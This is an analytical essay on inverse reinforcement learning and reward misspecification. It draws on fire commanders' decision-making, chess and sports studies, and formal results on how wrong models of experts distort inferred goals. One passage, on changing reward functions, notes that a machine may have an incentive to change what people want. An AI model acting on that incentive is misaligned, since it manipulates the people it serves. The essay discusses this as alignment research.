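Ng and Russell looked for one reward function that stays the same throughout the observed behavior, and most inverse reinforcement learning researchers have done the same. In the recognition-primed decision model, however, an expert who recognizes a situation also recognizes which goals are plausible in it. If a fire commander changes his assessment of a fire partway through, he may start pursuing a different goal. A single reward function fitted to his behavior over the whole fire could then describe a goal he never had.

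In their analysis of the 1985 interviews, Klein and colleagues recorded a new assessment of the situation only when new information led an officer to shift his goals or subgoals. They generally found three to five assessments per incident. The goals on their checklist were search and rescue, fire control, and property conservation.

### The apartment fire

One of the sharpest shifts came during the laundry-chute fire at the apartment building. The captain arrived about five minutes after the call and assumed that someone had noticed the fire soon after it started, so he expected his crews to get above it. He did not consider evacuating the building.

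He meant the first hose to go to the second floor but did not say so, and a lieutenant took it to the first floor on his own initiative. The fire stayed ahead of this hose and of the next two, which he sent to the second and third floors. Then he saw the smoke under the eaves that changed his assessment of the fire. (In the appendix to the same document, he sees flames on the ceiling of the top landing instead.) He pictured the fire climbing to the fourth floor and spreading along the hallway toward the front.

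Rescue was now his main goal, so he sent a crew to search the fourth floor. The front stairway had mattered little while he was fighting the fire from the back, but now the residents needed it to escape. He told the crews arriving on the second alarm to protect it and push the fire back along the hallway, and about 20 people got out.

A single reward function fitted to the captain's orders, with "stairway protected" as one of its features, would probably give the stairway a moderate value, which would be too high for the first few minutes and too low for the rest.

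### A fixed ranking or a remembered goal

Perhaps the captain's goals never changed. He may have valued lives most, then controlling the fire, then property, and simply learned that the fire was worse than he had thought. Let L be the value he places on the residents' lives and B the value he places on the building. To keep things simple, suppose that if he fights the fire he saves both or loses both, and that if he evacuates he saves only the residents. If he gives himself a probability c of containing the fire, fighting it is better when

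c·(L + B) > L, which is the same as c > L/(L + B)

If L is nine times B, he should fight the fire only when he is more than 90 percent sure of containing it. He might have been 95 percent sure in the basement and 30 percent sure after he saw the smoke, so the same values could explain both decisions. They could also explain how he treats the stairway, which is worth more to him when people need it.

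Alternatively, the captain may have retrieved each goal with a prototype rather than deriving it from a ranking. A shaft fire would have brought to mind putting it out, and a fire spreading through the building would have brought to mind rescue. This is closer to the RPD model, and it fits the fact that he did not consider evacuation in the basement. But his training may have built a ranking into the prototypes, in which case he would act on it without thinking about it.

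A single reward function can always represent goals that depend on the situation if it takes the situation as an input. The claim that an expert has a fixed reward function therefore rules out very little unless it also limits what can vary. A fixed ranking makes testable predictions if we assume the ratio of L to B is the same for every kind of fire. The two explanations then make different predictions for fires that match no prototype and for fires where the goal that comes to mind conflicts with a more important one.

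### When no prototype fits

An officer with a fixed ranking of goals knows what he wants even at a fire unlike any he has seen, though he may not know how to achieve it. If he gets his goals only by matching a fire to a prototype, he would also be unsure what to aim for, or would borrow a goal from another kind of fire.

The officers at the pumping station had little idea how to put out burning oil tanks, but they broadly agreed on their priorities. They decided to stop the fire from spreading before dealing with its source. They considered sending firefighters up the side of a full tank to spray foam on its burning rim, which had worked at earlier fires. This might have saved several million dollars of oil, but most of them thought it did not justify the lives they could lose if the tank burst. Later, when another tank seemed about to erupt, the captain in charge in the field pulled everyone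 back. These decisions support the view that experts rank their goals in a fixed order, at least when lives are weighed against property.

It does not show how much more the officers valued lives. A second captain put the value of the oil at around $200,000, so an observer's estimate of what the officers would give up to avoid the danger could vary at least tenfold, depending on whom he believed. This captain, who had once climbed a burning tank, recalled other tank fires that officers had left to burn because oil was cheap, and said that now "you'll have men go up (the tank) for the cost." Someone with a fixed trade-off between danger and money would accept more danger as the price of oil rose, but so would someone following changing expectations about his job.

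### When priorities conflict

An officer who ranks his goals in a fixed order should put the more important one first whenever he knows both are at stake. Some officers clearly did. At a mansion fire, a chief who was already short of firefighters heard that someone was calling for help from a balcony. He took two companies off the fire to rescue the person, which meant he would almost certainly lose control of the fire.

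If the goal comes with the prototype, we would expect an officer to sometimes keep his original goal for too long. Klein and colleagues describe this as a potential weakness of fire commanders, who are reluctant to give up on extinguishing a fire even when they should. When a restaurant fire spread through a downtown high-rise, the commander gave up the building and moved his crews to the alleys, where they had a better chance of stopping the fire. A subordinate sharply disagreed and wanted to keep fighting the original fire. He may have been stuck on the wrong goal or just more hopeful about saving the building.

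A fire at a factory insulated with polyurethane is harder to classify. The chief knew that the smoke would be highly toxic, so he kept his crews outside and did not order a search, normally one of his first steps. It was after midnight, and he saw no cars or lights. A man had been inside but had escaped. The chief said he would have taken greater risks if there had been any sign of life, as a fixed ranking predicts. But Klein and colleagues suspect that his concern about the smoke made him less sensitive to the possibility that someone was inside. If so, the kind of fire he recognized influenced his beliefs about who needed saving, and therefore his goal, even if his ranking was fixed.

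### Methods that let goals change

Choi and Kim (2012), in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions*, argue that the assumption of a single reward function seldom holds in practice. Their method groups whole demonstrations and infers a reward function for each group. It could put fires where commanders mostly wanted to rescue people in one group and fires where they mostly wanted to save property in another, but it could not detect a change of goal partway through one fire.

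Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide a single demonstration by assigning each action to a subgoal. In the simplest version, a subgoal is a place the demonstrator is trying to reach. They assume that she pursues each subgoal rationally but with some random error. In one test, a simulated demonstrator visited three places on a grid and then returned to her starting point. Three methods that assume a single reward function failed to reproduce her behavior, while Michini and How's method found all four subgoals, including the return.

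Michini and How's method would probably do worse on the apartment fire. To save computing time, it considers only subgoals that the demonstrator reached, so it would miss one that the captain gave up, such as getting above the fire. It also ignores the order of the actions, which is important evidence that his goal changed. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (2018), Šošić, Rueckert and colleagues add that the method does not learn how the subgoals are related. Their version uses where and when actions occur to predict which subgoal the demonstrator will pursue in situations nobody has observed.

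*Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) lets a switch between reward functions depend on everything that has happened so far. A small neural network estimates which of several reward functions the demonstrator is following at each step. In one simulation, the demonstrator heads for a goal but becomes more likely to give up each time she meets a barrier. The method predicted her actions better than the alternatives, which either assumed one reward function or ignored her history when modeling switches. Sheng and colleagues write that it also recovered both goals most accurately, but in their table a method with a single reward function comes closer for the original goal.

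This demonstrator resembles the captain, whose crews kept finding the fire above them. But someone with a single fixed goal would also turn back after learning that the way was blocked. The method can show when behavior changes and what goal each part of the behavior seems to serve. Because it represents changing goals but not changing beliefs, it cannot show which of the person's values or beliefs changed.

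The method also cannot determine how many goals there are. When Sheng and colleagues applied it to recordings of people operating a robot arm, its predictions kept improving up to six goals, the most they tried. They illustrated four (approaching or leaving an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling) because with more, the segments became too short to interpret. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) presents the freedom to choose the number as an advantage, since researchers can decide how finely to distinguish goals. An analyst who allows the captain two goals may infer fire control and rescue, while an analyst who allows a single goal may infer protecting the residents by whatever means will work.

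These methods analyze behavior after it is over. To infer a commander's goals during a fire, an observer has to update their estimate after every order. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this kind of updating in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) describes an observer who also thinks of new candidate goals while watching. For example, in a game where players spell words with blocks, the observer might think of "pink" after seeing a player place an "i" on an "n."

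Such an observer can be slow to notice a change if he assumes the goal stays the same. Suppose he starts by giving fire control and rescue a 50 percent chance each, and each order is nine times as likely under the goal it suggests as under the other. He hears three orders that suggest fire control, then two that suggest rescue.

| Orders heard so far | Confidence in fire control, if the goal cannot change | Confidence in fire control, with a 10% chance of a change between orders |
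|---|---|---|
| Three for fire control | 99.9% | 98.5% |
| One more, for rescue | 98.8% | 47% |
| A second for rescue | 90% | 9% |

The observer who allows for changes in the commander's goal recognizes a new one after two orders, but he will sometimes mistake an unusual order for a change of goal.

### Constructed preferences and the standards of a role

Both explanations of the captain's behavior assume that his priorities existed before the fire, either as a ranking or as part of his prototypes. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no ready preference and form one when they have to choose, depending on how they are asked. Much of his evidence came from gambles. Many people choose a good chance of a small prize over a small chance of a large one, yet set a higher selling price on the second gamble. A fixed ranking cannot explain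 both answers. Slovic's explanation is that people give more weight to the size of the prize when naming a price.

Fire commanders have much more practice at their decisions than most people have with gambles, so their priorities may be more stable. But few are likely to have worked out how much danger to a crew they would accept to save a house, so their answer to an interviewer may depend partly on how the question is asked.

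In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system serving someone in a particular role should follow the standards appropriate to that role rather than the person's individual preferences. In their view, developers already do something like this when they train language models on people's judgments of answers, because the judges apply standards such as harmlessness and the preferences they express derive from those standards.

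A fire commander may likewise put lives first because his job requires it. This would explain how the officers at the pumping station could agree on priorities without a prototype. Priorities that come from the job would also be useful to someone building a machine to help at fires, who would not want it to copy one captain's reluctance to give up on a building.

Defenders of reward models can reply that standards still leave trade-offs to make. "Lives before property" does not specify how much danger a crew should face for a small chance that someone is inside, and an observer can represent any consistent answer with a reward function, using a different one for each role if necessary. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that the mathematics can accommodate changing goals, though it is not a reply to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Its model includes a set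 of possible reward functions and a rule for how a person moves among them, partly in response to what the machine does. This creates a new difficulty, because a machine may have an incentive to change what people want.

I think the reply succeeds as a point about representation, but it does not tell an observer where to get the numbers.

### Separating beliefs from goals

In the apartment fire, the captain's beliefs and the type of fire he recognized changed together. To find out which changed his goal, researchers would have to vary one at a time. They could give experienced officers two simulated fires that look like different familiar types but involve the same number of residents and equally valuable buildings. During each simulation, the researchers would ask the officers to estimate their chances of containing the fire.

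Officers with a fixed ranking should switch to evacuation at the same probability in both fires. If they switch at 90 percent in one and 60 percent in the other, the formula above implies that they value the residents' lives nine times as much as the building in the first fire but one and a half times as much in the second. This would count strongly against a fixed ranking, as long as the officers reported their beliefs accurately and evacuation was equally safe in both fires. Since being asked might make officers reconsider, the researchers should leave some officers unquestioned and check whether they evacuate at about the same time as the others.

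The researchers could also change what an officer believes without changing how the fire looks, for example by having a reliable witness report that a resident is still inside. An officer with a fixed ranking should respond immediately if he thinks a rescue is possible. One whose goals depend on the type of fire might carry on until he saw smoke or flames that he associated with a rescue. The captain who changed his plan because a woman insisted somebody was trapped on the third floor seems to have a fixed ranking, but reports of trapped people are common enough at apartment fires that they may be part of the prototype.

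## How good experts' first options are, and whether their errors are random

The "as if" argument for the noisy-rational model holds only if experts' first ideas are close to the best available and their errors look like random noise. Researchers have tested the first condition in chess and ball games, where someone other than the player can judge how good a move was. There is less evidence about whether the errors look random.

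### First moves in chess

Klein, Wolf and colleagues (1995), in *Characteristics of Skilled Option Generation in Chess*, tested the RPD model's prediction that an experienced person's first idea is usually satisfactory. They rated the moves that players thought of and found that the first ones were much better than chance.

A chess player can do far better than picking moves at random and still play much worse than the best. *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) used 56 positions from games between strong players, with about 29 legal moves in the simpler positions and 40 in the more complex ones. In the noisy-rational model, beating chance shows only that β is above zero.

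In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy and colleagues (2022) used a stricter test. They showed four chess positions to 34 players, most from a European university championship. Players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 more to list other candidates, and then four minutes to think before their final choice. Two grandmasters, helped by a chess program, rated each move from 1 for a losing blunder to 5 for the best move.

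The ten strongest players, all international masters or grandmasters, had first ideas that were significantly better than their second and third, and the extra four minutes did not improve their choices. For the other 24, the order in which moves came to mind had no clear relation to their quality, and more time helped. The masters' moves averaged only 3.75 on a scale where 4 is a good move with a definite purpose, so they often missed the best move, which in these positions began a complex combination or a deep plan.

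Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, gave the same positions to 92 weaker players. The first moves these players considered were not significantly better than their later ones, and they kept the first as their final choice only 37 percent of the time. Raab and colleagues still describe them as relying on their first idea, which is hard to reconcile with that figure. They also write that intuitive choices were no worse than deliberate ones, but the average expert rating in their results rises from 2.3 under time pressure to 2.9 without it.

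Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on how much thinking time helps strong players. As Chassy and colleagues recount, Calderwood and colleagues found in 1988 that masters played about as well at five seconds a move as at two minutes, while weaker players played worse at the faster pace. But Moxley and colleagues found in 2012 that players at every level tested, given five minutes, improved on their first idea in complex positions.

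The case that experts' first ideas are near-optimal is therefore strongest for masters. Chess ratings show who the masters are, but fire commanders have no such rating, so we can't tell whether a commander with 20 years of service is the equivalent of a grandmaster or of a keen club player.

### First ideas in ball games

Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, studied 85 teenage handball players from clubs in Germany and Brazil. The players watched 31 clips of attacks that each froze after about ten seconds. They immediately said what the player with the ball should do, then suggested other options, and finally picked the one they thought was best. They thought of 2.3 options on average and stayed with their first about 60 percent of the time.

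Four coaches from professional-level teams rated the players' options. According to Bennis and Pachur (2011), in *Simple Heuristics that Help Us Win*, the share that the coaches considered appropriate fell markedly after the first option each player thought of. The players would have done better to take that first option than the one they ended up choosing. If that holds for other experts, satisficing doesn't make their choices worse.

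Hepler (2008), in *Decision-Making in Sport*, points out that nothing forced the players to answer at once. Those who took longer to give their first answer gave better ones, so they may have compared several options before speaking. Hepler ran a similar test under time pressure, using basketball clips and 72 people. They kept their first idea on 70 percent of trials, and earlier ideas were again better than later ones. But Hepler found no support for the claim that they would have done better by thinking of only one option.

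The coaches also judged the options by their own idea of good handball. If a teenager had chosen a spectacular shot to impress his friends, the coaches would have rated it low even if his friends were impressed. Any finding that first ideas are good depends on the goal used to judge them. In chess, unlike in most work, the rules define that goal.

### Regular environments and good feedback

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman is known for showing how intuitive judgment goes wrong, and Klein for showing how well it works. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they tried to map their disagreement and found little. They agreed that whether to trust an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. Chess masters meet both conditions, and have learned 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Kahneman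 and Klein thought medicine and firefighting were fairly predictable too, but not the future price of a single stock or political events many years away. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a clear consensus that such expertise emerges only under conditions researchers can specify.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they were studying different occupations. Livestock judges, astronomers and chess masters tended to perform well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges tended to perform poorly. Nurses and physicians had a mixed record. Shanteau associated good performance with repetitive tasks, available feedback and decisions about things, and poor performance with changeable conditions and decisions about human behavior. Fire command has features from both lists. Commanders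 make decisions about a thing, the fire, and soon see how it responds, but conditions change by the minute.

Even good feedback usually covers only the action a person took. An officer who always attacks house fires from inside learns that this works, but not whether an outside attack would have been quicker. After hundreds of fires, her first idea will probably be reliable, but it may never become the best one. Meeting Kahneman and Klein's conditions is therefore better evidence that an expert's actions are workable than that they are close to optimal.

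### The sinkhole and the flat fire

The noisy-rational model can still fit an expert who falls short of the best action, as long as the errors have no pattern. In *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021) found a pattern in the errors of 43 British incident commanders, who had an average of nearly 23 years' service. British fire services have standard procedures for most incidents, but their guidance lets commanders depart from these for reasons such as saving a life. Each commander handled two simulated incidents on the same day, with moving images of the scene and actors playing the other people involved.

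In one incident, five young children had fallen down a deep sinkhole in a remote place. The procedure was to bring in a specialist rope rescue team before anyone went down, but the guidance allowed a commander to act sooner, for example by lowering a firefighter on equipment that could not pull him back up. The other incident was a contained fire in a high-rise flat that endangered nobody. The procedure required two crews with hoses, one to fight the fire and one to protect the first crew's escape route. Sending in the first crew alone would have been quicker, but the fire did not justify it.

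| Where the commander departed from procedure | Commanders |
|---|---|
| Only at the sinkhole, where the guidance allowed it | 5 |
| Only at the flat fire, where it did not | 18 |
| At both | 5 |
| At neither | 15 |

Butler and colleagues suspect that stress led commanders to keep to the procedure at the sinkhole. Laboratory studies suggest that people under acute stress deliberate less and rely more on rules and habits. A blood test showed signs of stress after the sinkhole incident but not after the flat fire. The commanders' own stress ratings differed less between the two incidents, and were clearly higher for the sinkhole at only one of four points. Butler and colleagues do not report whether the most stressed commanders were the ones who kept to the procedure. The cause may instead have been familiarity, because most of the commanders had probably attended many fires in flats and had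 shortcuts of their own, but at a sinkhole they may have had only the procedure to rely on.

Waiting at the sinkhole may also not have been a mistake. The guidance permitted commanders to act early but did not oblige them to, and a firefighter stuck at the bottom would have been a sixth person to rescue. The departures at the flat fire are harder to defend. But whether or not these choices were mistakes, an observer trying to infer the commanders' goals would have to explain why so many of them risked their crews when no lives were at stake and refused to when five children were trapped.

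### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Suppose that, by an officer's own goals, departing from procedure at a certain kind of incident is better than following it by Δ points. Under the noisy-rational model, if p is the probability that she departs,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β·Δ

With Δ at 1 and β at 2, she departs 88 percent of the time and makes the wrong choice the other 12 percent. An observer who knows β can still estimate Δ despite these errors. His estimate may be well off after a few incidents, but it settles at 1 as he sees more.

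Now suppose that this kind of incident is stressful, and that stress pulls her toward the procedure with a strength of b:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β·Δ − b

If b is 3, she departs only 27 percent of the time. An observer who leaves out b will estimate Δ as Δ − b/β, or −0.5, and conclude that she prefers the procedure by half a point, although she would be a full point better off departing from it. Watching her at a thousand more incidents makes him more certain of this. Assuming a different β doesn't correct the mistake, because it changes the size of his estimate but not its sign.

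Of Butler's 43 commanders, 10 departed from procedure at the sinkhole and 23 at the flat fire. By the same calculation, an observer who sets β to 1 and assumes the commanders share the same goals will infer that departing was worth 1.2 points less than following procedure at the sinkhole and 0.1 points more at the flat fire. He would conclude that British fire commanders slightly favor risking a crew to save time at a harmless fire, but firmly oppose risking a crew for five children.

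Stress is an especially difficult source of error because it usually rises with the danger to life, so an observer may mistake its effect for the value an officer places on lives. He could estimate b and subtract it if he watched the same officer calm and stressed, with the same lives in danger, but he can rarely make that comparison in real incidents.

Some errors vary in size but don't lean in any one direction, and those are easier to allow for. In Medvegy and colleagues' experiment, players chose worse moves under time pressure in tactical positions, where one slip can lose the game, but not in positions that called for long-term planning. If the slips are random, the observer can account for this difference by giving each kind of position its own β.

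Chassy and colleagues found errors that lean in one direction. They gave 63 chess players, some of them among the best in the world, five seconds to view a position, then asked them to rate who was winning on a seven-point scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. Measured against a chess program's evaluations, the players' errors were larger when there were more pieces on the board and when one side was further ahead. Because a decisive advantage is at the end of the scale, a player who misjudges one can only rate the game as closer than it is. A fire commander who made the same kind of error would spend too long trying to save buildings that were already lost, and an observer might conclude that he cared too much about property.

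### Whose goals a trained pattern serves

Psychologists have described in some detail how practice produces recognition. In the theory that Chassy and colleagues favor, a chess player first learns small groups of pieces that often occur together. The most common groups grow into larger structures with room for details that vary, and the player comes to associate them with typical moves, plans and even emotions. Hepler describes a similar process in sport, where each repetition strengthens the link between a situation and an action. In both accounts, the learner can form these associations without wanting the result that made the action worth repeating. Which actions the learner picks up depends on who chose the exercises and who decided what counted as success.

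Winning shapes a chess player's patterns, so they serve her own goal, which is to win. A young handball player mostly repeats what his coach tells him to practice. If he passes whenever two defenders close in, that may reflect the coach's dislike of losing the ball more than his own.

The two-crew rule for high-rise fires comes from national guidance, so commanders who follow it may reveal the priorities of the people who wrote it, as officers on a cruiser do when they follow the rules of engagement. But 23 of the 43 commanders broke the rule, so those 23 had not simply absorbed their employer's priorities. Butler and colleagues asked the commanders in interviews whether organizational or cultural matters had influenced them, but used the answers only to confirm what each commander had done.

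The commanders who skipped the second crew may have learned to do so from experience, without caring any less about their firefighters. Suppose the second crew is needed at one such fire in 200. A commander who leaves it out at 100 fires has a 61 percent chance of never needing it (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61), and he saves a few minutes each time. A fire service with records of 10,000 such fires would expect about 50 in which the second crew was needed. The official procedure may then serve the commander's own goals better than his habit does, and an observer who inferred his goals from the habit would underestimate how much he values his crew. Telling him the figure would be a simple test of this. If he then started sending the second crew, his habit had reflected his estimate of the danger rather than how much danger he would accept.

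### Where near-optimality is a fair assumption

Few studies measure the quality of experts' decisions outside games, so the assessments below are based mostly on how well each kind of work meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

| Work | What the expert can learn from | Is near-optimality a fair assumption? |
|---|---|---|
| Chess at master level | A clear result to every game, and programs that check every move | Yes, except in very complicated positions |
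| Routine fires | Quick results, but only for the action taken | For avoiding common dangers, yes; for rare dangers or fine trade-offs, no |
| Naval air defense | Frequent exercises, but very few real attacks | For applying the rules of engagement, perhaps; for judging a pilot's intent, no |
| Telephone triage | Whatever the doctor later hears about the patient | Only where someone reports the outcomes back |
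| Unprecedented emergencies | Almost nothing comparable | No |
| Picking stocks | Prices that depend mostly on things nobody can foresee | No |

An observer has to make this judgment for each kind of decision, because the same expert can belong in more than one row. Butler's commanders faced both a routine fire and a nearly unprecedented rescue on the same day, in either order.

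## How much a wrong model of the expert distorts the inferred goals

Researchers have proved that a slightly wrong model of the expert leads to only slightly wrong goals in some cases, but can reverse the inferred goals in others. If the error were always small, an observer could accept it and use the noisy-rational model for most experts, but if a slight mistake could reverse the goals, the observer would need to know in detail how each expert decides. Researchers disagree more about which cases are likely to arise than about the mathematics.

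### Mistakes that do no harm

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) consider an observer who has unlimited data and so knows exactly how often the demonstrator takes each action in each situation. The observer looks for a reward function that would produce this behavior under an assumed model of how the demonstrator chooses actions, but the demonstrator follows a different rule. The model is robust to that error if every reward function the observer could infer is equivalent to the demonstrator's true one.

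They use a weaker and a stronger standard of equivalence between reward functions. The weaker standard requires the same policies to be optimal under both, so a machine that optimizes the inferred reward function does what is best for the expert. The stronger standard also requires both to rank all other policies in the same order, including policies that choose partly at random. This full ranking determines how she would trade one goal for another.

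The noisy-rational model survives many mistakes by the weaker standard. Skalse and Abate prove that the observer finds the right optimal policies if, in every situation, the demonstrator takes the best action more often than any other. She doesn't have to follow the exponential rule. By the stronger standard, the only harmless mistake is a wrong β, which stretches or shrinks all the rewards together. An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no margin by either standard. (Strictly, the result for the noisy-rational model covers only people who take every action at least occasionally, but Skalse and Abate expect most reasonable algorithms to treat an action that nobody takes as merely rare.)

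Skalse and Abate do not discuss recognition, but their condition is easy to apply to an expert who acts on her first workable idea. She meets it if the action she takes most often is the best one, however much she loses by her other choices. An officer who finds the best way into a building at 40 percent of fires, and uses two terrible ones at 30 percent each, meets the condition. The officer in the earlier example, who always uses the front door (worth 8 to her) and never the side door (worth 10), does not. An observer can therefore infer the wrong optimum even when experience has made an expert's first ideas reliably good.

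Even when an officer meets the condition, the observer can be wrong about everything except her favorite option. Suppose another officer, with the same values, uses the side door at 90 percent of fires, the roof at 7 percent and the front door at 3 percent, because her training covered roofs more than front doors. The roof is worth only 2 points to her. An observer who assumes β is 1 correctly infers that she likes the side door best, but puts the roof ln(7/3), or about 0.85 points, above the front door. If debris blocks the side door, a machine that relies on his estimate will go in through the roof, which is worth 6 points less to her than the front door.

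### Mistakes that can reverse the goals

Sorting reward functions into equivalent and not equivalent does not distinguish small errors from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means they rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The distance also limits how much a person could lose if a machine pursued the wrong reward function, relative to the gap between her best and worst policies.

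By this measure, no demonstrator model in which behavior changes smoothly with rewards can guarantee a small error, however closely it matches the person's behavior. Suppose an officer prefers an inside attack to an outside one by a thousandth of a point. With β at 1, she goes inside 50.025 percent of the time, compared with 49.975 percent if her preference were reversed. An observer who is off by a tenth of a percentage point can therefore get her preference backward.

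Skalse and Abate concede that people are unlikely to care so little about everything. They prove that fixing the overall size of the rewards does not solve the problem, because a large reward can consist mostly of points that the person gets whatever she does. But this kind of error does little practical harm. The nearly indifferent officer loses a thousandth of a point when a machine picks the wrong attack, and the distance looks large only because her best and worst policies earn almost the same reward.

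Experts who act by recognition create nearly the opposite difficulty, because they do the same thing almost every time. Under the noisy-rational formula with β at 1, an option that an officer uses once in 100 fires appears 4.6 points worse than her usual one, and one she uses once in 1,000 appears 6.9 points worse. Few observers will watch enough fires to tell these two rates apart. The difference in rates may also reflect how easily each option comes to mind. Skalse and Abate do not discuss this difficulty.

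Skalse and Abate's more worrying results concern the observer's assumptions about time and about how the world works. IRL models usually include a discount factor γ, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. They prove that even a tiny error in γ can cause a large error in the inferred rewards. Their example has three states, which could represent an officer's choice between attacking a fire at once and laying a backup hose first. The rewards below are illustrative.

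| | One set of goals | Another set of goals |
|---|---|---|
| Laying the backup hose | 0 | −99 |
| Attacking after laying it | 10 | 110 |
| Attacking at once | 9 | 9 |
| Total for laying it first, if γ is 0.99 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Total for laying it first, if γ is 0.95 | 9.5 | 5.5 |

An officer whose γ is 0.99 lays the hose first under either set of goals. An observer who thinks her γ is 0.95 sees the same behavior and draws the same conclusion in both cases. But at 0.95 the two sets of goals call for different actions, and his conclusion must be wrong for at least one of them. A smaller error in γ has the same effect if the rewards are more extreme.

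No real officer is that averse to laying a hose. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that an observer might avoid the result by ruling out such reward functions, as long as he keeps the true one. Someone who has interviewed fire officers could probably rule out unrealistic rewards for laying hoses, but less easily for danger to a crew.

They illustrate errors about how the world works with someone walking on a slippery floor. When she tries to go right, she is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right. One possible reward function gives a point for any move to the right. Another takes away a point for moving straight right but gives two for each diagonal. Moves to the left have the opposite rewards. Both functions average one point for trying to go right, so she behaves identically under either. On a dry floor she never moves diagonally, so she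 would go left under the second reward function.

The same problem can arise when an observer knows less about fires than the fire officer he is watching. If he doesn't know why she won't attack a house fire from the back, he could see her send a crew inside and infer that she places little value on their safety.

Many people also discount future rewards steeply over the near term and more gently later, which IRL models do not usually allow for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, find that for such people IRL generally cannot infer enough about the rewards to identify the right optimal policy.

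### The right model under new conditions

An observer can model the demonstrator correctly and still infer rewards that fail under other conditions. Even with a perfect model of the walker and unlimited data from the slippery floor, he couldn't tell which direction she would want to go on a dry one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this problem is general. Under the noisy-rational model, the inferred rewards rank policies correctly in the conditions where the observer collected his data. If the effects of actions or the discount factor change at all, a correct ranking is no longer guaranteed, and the error can be as large as the scale of the rewards allows.

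The remedy is to watch the demonstrator under different conditions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that two sufficiently different sets of conditions can be enough, and gives a method for choosing among those available. The method first cycles through all of them, then requests demonstrations where they would be most informative about the parts of the reward function that are still uncertain. After n rounds, the loss from using the inferred rewards under any of these conditions is roughly proportional to 1/n. In the paper's experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives.

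The main proofs assume that the demonstrator follows the noisy-rational rule with a known β, and that her reward is a weighted sum of known features. Villin and colleagues add that the guarantees still hold if she departs from the rule, but with an additional error proportional to how far she falls short. This is encouraging for inferring the goals of experts whose first ideas are nearly optimal.

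The method less clearly suits people who decide by recognition. A noisy-rational robot operator remains the same kind of decision maker when an object's weight changes, but a commander may have no prototype for fires that behave differently. This happened to the officers at the pumping station, who then deliberated much more. The observer would be combining data from an expert with data from someone closer to a novice, and would need a different demonstrator model for each.

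### When the error stays in proportion

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more hopeful in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they also begin with a bad case. They measure a demonstrator model's error by its KL divergence from the person's behavior. This is 0 when the model gives every action the right probability, and it rises when the person often takes actions to which the model gives a low probability.

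In their example, someone chooses a number between 0 and 1, and an observer wants to know whether she prefers high numbers or low ones. She chooses 1, so he infers that she prefers high numbers. In fact she prefers low ones but wildly overrates a tiny range of numbers around 1. Because the range is so small, her behavior as a whole hardly differs from what his model predicts.

Hong and colleagues prove that a demonstrator's behavior can be as close to the model as one likes while the squared error in the inferred rewards is more than half the largest possible. Someone could construct such a demonstrator for any task with a continuous range of actions and any set of observations, and the observed actions would be the ones she is most likely to take. The construction places her bias at exactly the actions in the data. They call this adversarial and doubt that it occurs in practice.

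A trained habit somewhat resembles this adversarial case, since it favors the actions that an observer keeps seeing, but it is not a small departure from the model. For the officer who always uses the front door, even the best-fitting β gives her actual choice a probability of only about a third, for a KL divergence of about 1.1. A departure this large can mislead an observer about her goals even if no adversary chose it.

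The hopeful result is an upper limit on the expected error. If θ stands for the true reward parameters, θ̃ for the inferred ones and D for the average KL divergence over the situations the person meets, then

E‖θ̃ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c)·D

Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit. The number c measures how sharply the probabilities of actions curve as the rewards change, and the proof requires c to be above 0 for both the person and the model. Roughly, this means that if raising some reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further must never make that action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a small maze in which this condition fails. Moving up was best when a certain reward was between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it was between 4 and 6.

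The condition also fails when a commander has only one option in mind, which was the most common case in the fireground interviews. The commander takes that option with probability 1 whatever its reward, so the probability doesn't curve at all. No value of c above 0 satisfies the condition, and the limit on the error no longer applies. Hong and colleagues did not consider this case.

Skalse and Abate have two other objections. Hong and colleagues compare reward functions by the distance between their parameters, which can be tiny even when the functions rank policies in opposite orders. They also assume that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true in practice. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations.

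Their simulations support the hopeful view for some common biases. In three small mazes, the demonstrator could head for a distant goal worth 3 points or a nearer one worth 1, with a 30 percent chance of going astray at each step. Some demonstrators underestimated that chance, and others cared too little about later rewards. In a spacecraft-landing game, the observer had to infer the landing pad's location from pilots who misjudged their thrusters or were still learning. In each case, the error in the inferred reward rose at most in proportion to the error in the model. However, a commander either thinks of the rope or doesn't, while the researchers could increase all these biases gradually from zero.

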